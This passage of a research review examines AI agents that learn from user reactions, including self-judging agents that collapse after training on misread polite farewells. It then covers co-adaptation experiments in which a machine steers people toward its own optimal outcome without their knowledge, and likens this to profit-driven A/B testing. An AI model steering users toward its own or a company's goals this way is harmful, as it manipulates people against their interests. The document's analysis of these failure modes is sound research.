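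Cursor also uses feedback less directly. In Robinson's account, staff use ratings and comments from users to identify Composer's weaknesses, then write tests and training tasks that target them. Staff can catch a mistaken complaint at that stage, before it affects the weights. Some of Cursor's tests now cover when an agent should object or ask a question, and when it should trust a user who has explicitly confirmed a decision.

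## Nightly learning from users' reactions over weeks and months

A small model that learns on its owner's phone, unlike Composer, has no staff behind it, so a program has to decide which of the day's attempts are worth learning from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much that decision matters. In 127 runs, some a year long, a small language model worked by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted.

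### The daily cycle and the five judges

The agent is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its original weights stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each day the agent attempts 30 tasks. In most experiments these come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where it must find and buy what a user requests. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. A simulated user then reacts, and the judge decides whether to use the attempt for training. Each night the agent trains on the accepted attempts, along with recent ones from earlier nights, to make the steps in them more likely. Each morning it is tested on 50 tasks that it never trains on and scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases match the requests. Like PAHF, the agent learns online and is not a meta-learner.

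Kongsilp compared five judges. The first uses the true outcome and accepts any attempt that earns at least half of the shop's marks. The second uses the user's stated verdict. It looks up which kind of reaction the simulation chose, such as praise or a complaint, so it never misreads one. These two are ideals that no product could have. The third judge is the agent itself, which assesses its own steps and purchase. The fourth is also the agent, but it sees what the user said as well. The fifth is a separate model that reads the request and the user's reaction but not the agent's work. Its weights are frozen, so the agent's training cannot change it.

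The first experiment left out the reader of reactions and gave each of the other judges five runs of 14 days.

| Judge | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The self-judging agents had started well, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 every one had fallen below its own day-7 score. One run crashed early, and with so few runs left, the final difference between self-judgment and no learning was not statistically significant.

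Almost all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something on 19% of the exam tasks and earned an average of 67 points per purchase, or about 13 points per task overall. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something on 99% of the tasks and earned an average of 63 points per purchase, or about 62 per task. It had learned to press the "Buy Now" button, but it was no better at choosing products. Such a simple routine may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples and to lose again.

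The self-judging agents did not recover with more time. Five agents that also received the user's reactions ran for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at 0. A single run given the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Three other adapter designs also failed to prevent the decline, including two that froze older adapters to protect what the agent had already learned.

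*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. When the same weights produce the answers and judge them, an update that improves one skill can improve the other, so progress is quick at first. But a wrong judgment makes the answers worse and then the judge, which makes further mistakes more likely. Kongsilp's self-judging agents did accept many failures, which made up between 17% and 47% of their lessons. Unlike the agents trained on the true outcome, however, agents with any other judge, including themselves, tried again after a rejection, and a successful second attempt also went into preference training. No run separated the effect of these retries from that of the judge.

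Some kinds of training can be unstable even when the reward is based on a true outcome. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a larger Qwen model learned programming by reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the reward was verifiable, so a bad judge could not have caused the collapse.

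### From a polite farewell to a collapse

The reader of reactions went through three versions. The first learned mainly from a data set of real chatbot users' follow-up messages, introduced in *WildReward* (2026). Kongsilp tested this version with a simulated user who reacted to each outcome with one kind of sentence, and four of the five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14. The agents in those four runs had learned from at most seven attempts in two weeks, compared with about 250 for agents trained on the true outcome.

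For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the simulated user more lifelike. Depending on the outcome and its assigned personality, it might praise, complain, settle for something, move on without comment or give up politely. The second version of the reader learned from 47,800 reactions that a much larger model had labeled, none of them about shopping.

On the first day of one run, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. The agent bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score of 100, with a confidence of 0.92, and the attempt became a lesson.

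That night, training made each step of the failed attempt more likely. Each step counted separately, so a failed attempt that reached the 15-step limit counted as much as four or five ordinary purchases. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such farewells on their first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

Once an agent collapses, it keeps training on its own failures. This user gives up after about half of the attempts in which the agent buys nothing, so an agent that never buys gets about 15 farewells a day. In a later test, the second version misclassified 15.8% of farewells and polite complaints as approval. At that rate, about two more failed attempts are added to the lessons every night, with no successes to offset them. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failures. When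 Kongsilp counted each attempt only once and let the agent train only after five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

### Asking first whether a reaction is a verdict

In the second version, the reader scored only how satisfied the user was. A warm farewell can score highly on that measure because it contains no complaint, even though the user is thanking the agent for its effort and not for the result. In the third version, the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Thanks for trying, sarcasm, hedging, settling and silence are not clear verdicts, so the agent learns nothing from them. For example, the reader gives "Perfect, exactly what I needed" a high score but does not score "I guess that'll do" at all.

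| Version | What it asks | Simulated user | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | How satisfied is the user? | Plain | 34–59 in four, 6 in one |
| Second | How satisfied is the user? | Lifelike | 55 and 57 in two, 0–3 in three |
| Third | Is this a verdict? If so, how satisfied is the user? | Lifelike | 53–60 in four, 0 in one |

On the same recorded reactions, the third version mistook only 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints for approval. But it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The test overstates the third version's accuracy, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing the collapses, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers farewell. A single misread farewell still ruined the fifth run on its first night.

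A larger model would not necessarily interpret reactions more accurately. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels also generated some of the difficult reactions, and when it later classified them, it mislabeled about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy ones as approval.

### Clean lessons that still faded

Kongsilp extended the third version's runs to 60 days. The four healthy runs fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judgment. Agents trained on the true outcome stayed near 62. Bad lessons can hardly explain the decline, because at most 10% of the lessons in the four runs were failures.

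However, clear approval was so rare that these agents learned from only about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as agents given the true outcome. The nightly training also repeats the latest 40 to 50 of these attempts. At 20 new attempts a day, each one drops out after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for about three weeks. The agents may have trained too often on the same few purchases, though nobody has tested this. Agents with the first version of the reader had even fewer attempts to learn from and kept their gains, but their runs lasted only 14 days. Kongsilp proposes limiting an agent given the true outcome to learning from two attempts a day, which would show whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

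An agent would have more training data if it used what people say as well as whether they approve. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that models improved when trained on raw conversations with real users, without ratings or a reward model. Its method is self-distillation, which LOFA also uses to learn from customers' corrections.

### When users cannot see the outcome

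The shop's users always knew what the agent had bought. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the agent handled customer service for an airline and a retailer on the τ²-bench benchmark. Another language model played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the company's database. The benchmark checks that database to determine whether the agent did the job.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer ended with "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide." The third version of the reader scored this conversation 100, with a confidence of 0.99. It had correctly identified that the customer was satisfied, but the customer was wrong about the outcome. In 80% of the conversations the reader accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

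The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on the first and last of the 30 days, averaged over three runs. Telecom was a third domain that the agent never practised.

| Model size and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
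| 0.6 billion, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

The larger model nearly stopped completing airline tasks when it learned from reactions. The smaller one did not, perhaps because it learned from only about two conversations a day. Even learning from the true outcome lowered both models' overall scores. In that case, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often, and their skills on other tasks may have faded as a result. Changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance, and there was no run without learning for comparison.

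Before these runs, Kongsilp had the reader judge conversations with untrained agents. On airline tasks, it detected approval after 30% of the failures but only 6% of the successes. Some successes required the agent to refuse a request, which probably pleased few customers. *WildReward* found similar noise among real users, some of whom complained when a model had rightly refused them. An EEG decoder can also rank failure above success when a correct action startles people.

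Real people also misjudge such work. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of the benchmark. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that the database check recorded as failures. Some may have been right, because the check can reject acceptable solutions. The same study suggests that real users are easier to read than simulated ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages when playing a customer, compared with 15% for people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise found that real users were blunter than simulated ones, and often confrontational when a service failed. Polite farewells may therefore mislead a reader less often with real users.

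### What the correlation shows

Kongsilp pooled 97 of the 14-day shop runs and compared the share of failures among each run's lessons with its final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always scored lower. The number of lessons mattered less. With the stated verdict, agents that learned from a handful of attempts, none of them failures, scored as high as 61.

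Much of the correlation comes from differences between judges. None of the runs with the true outcome had failed lessons, and all of them ended near 63. Without those runs, the correlation weakens to −0.61. Among the self-judging runs, the share of failures hardly separated good results from bad ones.

Cause and effect also run in both directions. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its tasks, and its judge accepts a fraction h of successes and f of failures, the share of failures among its lessons is

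$$\frac{f(1-s)}{f(1-s)+hs}$$

If h is 12% and f is 1%, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks draws about 1% of its lessons from failures. At a 15% success rate, that share rises to about 32%, even though the judge is just as accurate. So once an agent has collapsed, for whatever reason, its low success rate makes it accumulate lessons from failures. The first nights are also dangerous because a new agent fails most of the time and has few good lessons to outweigh a bad one.

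The first night gives better evidence about causes, because all the agents start at about the same level. Of the 20 shop runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything. This is strong evidence that an early failure can ruin an agent of this kind, although the runs also differed in the version of the reader and the type of user. A cleaner test would insert a single failure into otherwise identical lessons. Larger models could be less fragile, because they may judge themselves better and depend less on any one lesson.

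### Getting more from one piece of feedback

When feedback is scarce, an agent can also retry a task after the user has left. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a set of 4,200 office and research tasks for studying agents that get feedback once per task. The agent works with files and delivers a result, such as a spreadsheet, and a simulated user returns a score and a comment.

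The Self-Rewarded Exploration method saves a copy of the workspace before the agent starts. When computing time is available, the agent makes seven more attempts, each in its own copy of that workspace. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the delivered work and the user's feedback, and writes a checklist. The frozen model then scores each new attempt against the checklist, and the agent trains on their relative scores.

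This is self-judgment too, but the judge does not change as the agent trains, and its scores only have to rank the attempts. Suppose three attempts deserve 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and a lenient judge adds 0.3 to each. A rule that accepts scores of 0.5 or more, like the one Kongsilp used for true outcomes, would now accept all three. The comparison subtracts the group's average, which gives −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3 with either set of scores, but this does not cancel errors that differ between attempts.

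The new method raised a small Gemma model's average score on new research tasks from 21.3 to 41.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the one delivered attempt reached 37.0, or 38.4 with twice as many updates. The new method's lead was smaller on office tasks, where it raised the score from 40.2 to 46.8, compared with 44.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When Tan and colleagues withheld the user's feedback and based the checklist on the task alone, the research score still reached 37.4, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on that feedback.

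That may also be why bad feedback did little damage. In a shorter test, the score was 29.0 when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading and 28.2 with no feedback. Misleading comments could still alter the checklist. In one case, a comment reversed the direction of a ranking, and the error entered the checklist even though the task stated the correct order.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the nightly cycle with written instructions. After a failure, a language model writes a short instruction, such as "back up a file before changing it", which the agent can use at once. The system trains the weights later, while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. It first discards attempts made before the latest instruction, so that training does not penalise mistakes the instructions have already corrected. Xia and colleagues call this meta-learning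 because the weights learn to work well with instructions already adapted to past failures. Over 30 simulated workdays, the instructions raised one model's accuracy from 21.4% to 28.3%, and adding weight training raised it to 40.6%. The tasks became harder every day, so the study cannot show whether an agent's skill would fade as it did in the shop.

DEAL's agents also ran through their tasks only once, taking about a day on eight large processors, so they provide no evidence about months of use. Their simulated user was unusually well informed because it checked every delivered file against a hidden list of requirements. It still gave credit for plain text saved under a Word file's name until Tan and colleagues added an automatic format check. A customer who could not open the file at all would give much less useful feedback.

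## When both sides adapt: an experiment on steering

Unlike DEAL's simulated user, real people adjust to the agent, so an agent that learns from them learns from behaviour it has partly caused. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied this loop in a task simple enough to solve mathematically. It reports three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Each person moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position and on a number that a machine controlled and the person could not see.

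The machine had its own cost function to reduce, and it received implicit feedback from the person by observing where they put the cursor. Each session lasted 10 to 14 minutes.

### The game

Let h be the cursor's position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and let m be the machine's number. The person's cost, which set the height of the bar, was

$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

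and the machine's was

$$c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, where the bar disappears, while the machine would do best with both at 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so the outcome depends on how each takes the other into account.

Game theory distinguishes three possible outcomes. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing its own action while the other's stays the same. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads, choosing its action knowing how the other will respond. At a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, chosen so that the follower's best choice is the one the leader wants. For example, when a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, customers can still spend less, but many spend enough to qualify.

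The person's best position for a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best number for a fixed h is m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the machine copies the cursor instantly, so that m = h. The person's cost becomes

$$c_H=0.4h^2-0.16h+0.096$$

which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, although the person doesn't need to know that anyone is following.

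If the machine instead answers with m = (5/11)h, the cost becomes

$$c_H=\tfrac{48}{121}h^2+0.096$$

which is lowest at h = 0. The fraction 5/11 works because of the last two terms containing h or m in the original cost. The term in h rewards the person for going left, and the term in m rewards them for getting the machine's number to rise. With this rule the two cancel exactly, and the person has no reason to leave 0. The machine's number is then 0 as well, so the machine gets its ideal outcome.

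The table gives both sides' costs at these points, along with one that the second experiment aimed at.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

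The person's cost at the machine's optimum is 20% higher than with a machine that simply copies, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

### Why a faster machine helped

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number towards the cursor 60 times a second:

$$m\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha h$$

Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α. At α = 0 the machine did not adapt and stayed at −0.2. At 0.003 it took almost four seconds to close half the distance to a stationary cursor, and at 1 it copied the cursor instantly. People settled near −0.2 when the machine was slowest and near 0.2 when it was fastest.

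Suppose both sides are at −0.2 and the person tries moving to −0.1. If the machine stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they go back. If the machine copies them, the cost falls to 0.116, so they keep going. Someone who calculated the slope of their own cost with m held fixed would reach the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine was. The participants apparently learned by trying a move and watching the bar, which let them benefit from the machine's reaction without knowing about it.

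### Steering without knowing what people want

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule of the form m = Lh plus a constant, starting with a slope L of 1. To measure how the person reacted to a change in m, it ran pairs of trials with slightly different constants and compared where the person ended up. At a slope of 1, theory predicts that the person moves 0.02 left for every 0.1 the machine moves right. The machine then switched to the rule that best suited this reaction, with a slope of about 1.17, and the person adapted to it. After repeated rounds, the two sides should settle at a slope of about 1.35, where each correctly predicts the other's reactions.

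At that point the machine's cost has more than doubled, and the person's has fallen. The machine estimated people's reactions accurately, but it chose each new rule as if those reactions would stay the same, and the new rule changed them.

The third experiment dropped these estimates. The machine ran one trial with its current slope and one with a slightly different slope, compared its own cost in the two, and moved the slope in the cheaper direction. For example, suppose it tries slopes of 1 and 1.1 with a person who always finds the best position. Its costs are 0.020 and 0.026. With the step size of 2 that Chasnov and colleagues used, the new slope is

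$$1-2\times\frac{0.026-0.020}{0.1}=0.88$$

Over ten such rounds, the machine brought people close to 0, its own optimum, without ever estimating what they wanted. The plate-carrying robot that exploited trust, by contrast, needed an accurate model of its partner. Each person behaved sensibly throughout, looking for the smallest bar they could get, but the machine changed what their choices led to.

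The set-up resembles the two loops of meta-learning. The person adapts within a trial, as in the inner loop, and the machine learns across trials from the end result of that adaptation, as in the outer loop.

A person who understood this could resist by staying at 0.2 whatever the bar did. The machine's cost for a stationary cursor is lowest when it copies, so its slope would drift back towards 1. By the published formulas, the person's cost would first rise from 0.096 to 0.112 and eventually fall to 0.080. But the machine would need about eight pairs of trials to cover half the distance, and the experiment had only ten. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a machine could respond to such resistance with a more elaborate strategy, and the person could respond to that, without end, though they did not see this happen.

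### How well people matched the theory

The first experiment matched the predictions best. With the slowest and fastest machines, people's average positions did not differ significantly from the predicted −0.2 and 0.2. In the second experiment, people's reactions had the predicted slope by the end, but their positions stopped significantly short of the predicted point.

In the third, people's final positions were slightly to the right of 0, but not significantly (P = 0.07). The machine's slope was still significantly above 5/11. When the slope is slightly too high, the person's best position is slightly to the right of 0, so people may have been responding well to a machine that had not finished learning.

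A non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match when the sample is small, and this sample may have been smaller than stated. The supplement gives a t statistic and an effect size (Cohen's d) for each test. Dividing t by d should give the square root of the number of observations. In the third experiment the result is about 3, which implies about nine observations rather than 20.

Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a machine that initially ignored the cursor, and again with nine different optima for the machine. They also repeated all three experiments with differently shaped cost functions. People again moved towards the predicted points, which supports the main result. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) published the study in *Scientific Reports* under the same title.

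In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the first experiment to cursors that moved in two dimensions and machines that controlled two numbers. They tested each version on 30 new people, and faster machines again shifted the outcome from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium. This is not an independent replication, because the team included all three researchers from the original study. It also does not cover the third experiment, in which the machine steered people to its own optimum.

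### Training a prosthesis and its user together

In the cursor game, the two sides had partly opposed goals. The user of a prosthetic hand and the program that controls it have the same goal, so adaptation on both sides should be easier to justify. The program infers the intended movement from electrical signals in the forearm muscles, and the user can learn to produce clearer signals.

*Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control* (Igual and Igual, 2024) compares three ways of training such a program. Ten able-bodied people and three people with limb deficiencies wore an armband with eight sensors. They controlled an object on a screen by bending the wrist forwards and back, tilting it sideways, and opening or closing the hand. In the first protocol, they practised one movement at a time and could not see how the program interpreted their signals. The second also hid the program's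 output but added combinations of two or three movements. The third used the same combinations and showed the output live, so people could adjust while the program was learning from them.

After each kind of training, participants had 20 seconds to reach each target and had to hold it for one second. For targets that needed all three movements at once, the average completion rate rose from 53% to 65%. With eight such targets, this is about one more per person.

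The third protocol was significantly better than the first on all three measures, including how direct people's paths were and how often they entered a target before holding it. But the first protocol lacked both live feedback and combined movements. The second is a fairer comparison for live feedback, and Igual and Igual report no significant advantage of the third protocol over the second. They conclude that only the two changes together brought a clear improvement. They do not mention varying the order of the protocols, so some of the gain could also come from practice. The group with limb deficiencies improved too, but its three members were too few for a statistical test.

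### How fast the interface should learn

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, used simulations to ask how quickly each side should adapt. The simulated interface turned eight signals from a user's upper body into the two coordinates of a cursor. Many body movements therefore had little or no effect on the screen. If q is the list of body signals and B is the map that turns them into cursor coordinates, the user's reward for a movement is the share of it that gets through:

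$$r=\frac{\lVert Bq\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

A movement with a length of 3 in the directions that move the cursor and 4 in the directions that don't affect it earns a reward of 9/25, or 0.36. The simulated user repeats well-rewarded movements more often. The interface shifts its map towards the directions in which the user moves most, which doesn't require any information about the user's goal.

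De Santis simulated 400 combinations of learning rates, 20 times each. When the user and interface learned at similar rates, the directions they used were less than one degree apart on average by the end. Across all combinations, the gap averaged 11.5 degrees, compared with at least 40 degrees when only the user learned. An interface that adapted much faster than its user made the pair unstable. If the user's rate is unknown, De Santis advises erring toward a slower interface, which takes somewhat longer and may be somewhat less efficient.

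Simulated users generally changed their movements more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one, so users still had to learn even when the interface adapted.

De Santis checked the model of the user against recordings of ten people, and it followed their learning fairly closely. But those people had used a fixed interface, so the recordings provide no evidence about how people react when the map changes while they are using it. De Santis acknowledges that such changes could confuse users and hurt their performance. The simulations measure how much of a movement reaches the cursor, and an interface could score well on this even if the cursor misses its targets.

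### The case for adapting only the user

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that in principle the machine does not have to adapt at all. In their terms, the user has an encoder, the way their intentions become brain signals, and the machine has a decoder, which turns the signals into movement. The error L depends on the two as a pair. Suppose co-adaptation eventually finds the best possible pair, E\* and D\*. Engineers could then have installed D\* on the first day and let the user learn E\*:

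$$\min_{E,\,D}L(E,D)=\min_{E}L(E,D^*)$$

Co-adaptation cannot improve on this, and it can do worse. The table shows the error in an invented case with two encoders and two decoders.

| | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 3 | 4 |
| New encoder | 5 | 1 |

If the user and the machine take turns improving, they never leave the top left corner, because either change alone increases the error. If engineers install the new decoder straight away, the error rises to 4, then falls to 1 once the user has learned to use it.

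To find D\* in advance, engineers need to know what the user is trying to achieve and which encoders a person can learn. Merel and colleagues solved this problem for one common type of decoder, assuming that users want to minimise the squared error and cannot greatly alter their pattern of brain activity. They tested the solution in computer simulations and with people who controlled a simulated prosthesis without an implant. People learned to use the fixed decoder, and it performed better, as the theory predicted. Merel and colleagues add that designers of co-adaptive decoders face the same unknowns.

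The argument seems to contradict De Santis's results because the two make different assumptions. Merel and colleagues assume a user who eventually learns the best encoder for any given decoder. De Santis's simulated users often settled on a much worse encoder within the equivalent of a 10- to 15-minute session, and an interface that adapted to them compensated for this. De Santis also compared the adaptive interface with an ordinary fixed one, not with the best one engineers could have calculated.

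A fixed decoder has another problem outside the laboratory. Igual and Igual note that muscle signals change with fatigue and skin conductivity. A decoder that was ideal in the morning may not be by evening, and then either the user has to keep relearning or the machine has to adapt. A fixed decoder therefore makes most sense when signals are stable and the user has plenty of time to practise.

### Finding out who learned

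Merel and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell from a better score who did the learning. It may have been only the machine or only the user, or both may have changed and done no better than if one of them had. Co-adaptation has added something only if the pair does better than it could with only one of them adapting.

Few studies can separate these cases. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 publications on people and machines that adapt to each other. The most common measures were effectiveness (24 publications), efficiency (15) and accuracy (10). Only two publications reported learning rates. The reviewers often could not tell whether "accuracy" referred to the task or to the algorithm, and one study based its figures for accuracy and efficiency on participants' impressions. Fifteen publications had fewer than ten participants,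 and 23 reported none.

A cross-over test would be more informative. After training, researchers could pair the trained user with the original machine, and the adapted machine with a new user. If the trained user does equally well with the original machine, the machine's adaptation added little. Studies can also measure each side separately. Chasnov and colleagues measured the slopes of both sides' reactions, and MIND MELD similarly gave coached teachers the original calibration drives again.

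### Choosing the rate, the cost and the display

Together, the cursor game and De Santis's simulations favour machines that respond quickly to what a person does but change their way of responding slowly enough for the person to keep up. The fastest machine in the game was the best for people, and it always followed the same rule, m = h, which they could learn within a trial. In De Santis's simulations, the interface kept changing the rule itself, and learning too fast caused instability.

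The choice of cost matters more, because the steering method in the third experiment would work just as well to minimize the person's cost. If the machine had measured the person's cost in each pair of trials instead of its own, the ideal slope would have been 7. The person would then have settled at 0.1, the machine's number would have been 0.7, and the bar would have vanished. Chasnov and colleagues mention exoskeletons as machines whose cost is chosen to benefit the user. Exoskeletons can adjust themselves to reduce the energy their wearer uses.

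A company's product may have a different cost, such as lost sales. The paired trials in the third experiment are much like A/B tests, comparing two versions of a rule on one measured result. A company that repeatedly kept the more profitable version could steer its customers in the same way, without a model of what they want or any intention to manipulate them.

What people can see also affects the outcome, and more information does not always help. Isa and colleagues gave one group a small heat map around the cursor, with lighter dots where the cost would be lower. The other groups saw only a circle whose size showed their current cost. With the heat map, people's positions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium.

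The heat map was accurate only if the machine stayed still. In the original game, a person at 0.2 with a copying machine would see lighter dots to the left, because moving to −0.07 would cut their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 if the machine stayed at 0.2. But the machine follows, and their cost rises to 0.108. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map mainly when the machine was slow and its reactions were hard to anticipate. Part of the shift may have a simpler explanation. The heat-map version ran at 24 samples a second and the circle version at 60. If the machine updated once per sample, it was 2.5 times slower for the heat-map group, which would by itself push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

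A better map would include the machine's reaction. With a copying machine, it would correctly point to 0.2, but it would not reveal steering. Once the machine's slope is 5/11, an accurate map points to 0, because that is the person's best position under the new rule. To notice the change, people would need a record of earlier trials, which would show that the smallest bar they could achieve had grown by about 10% since the machine began adjusting its rule.
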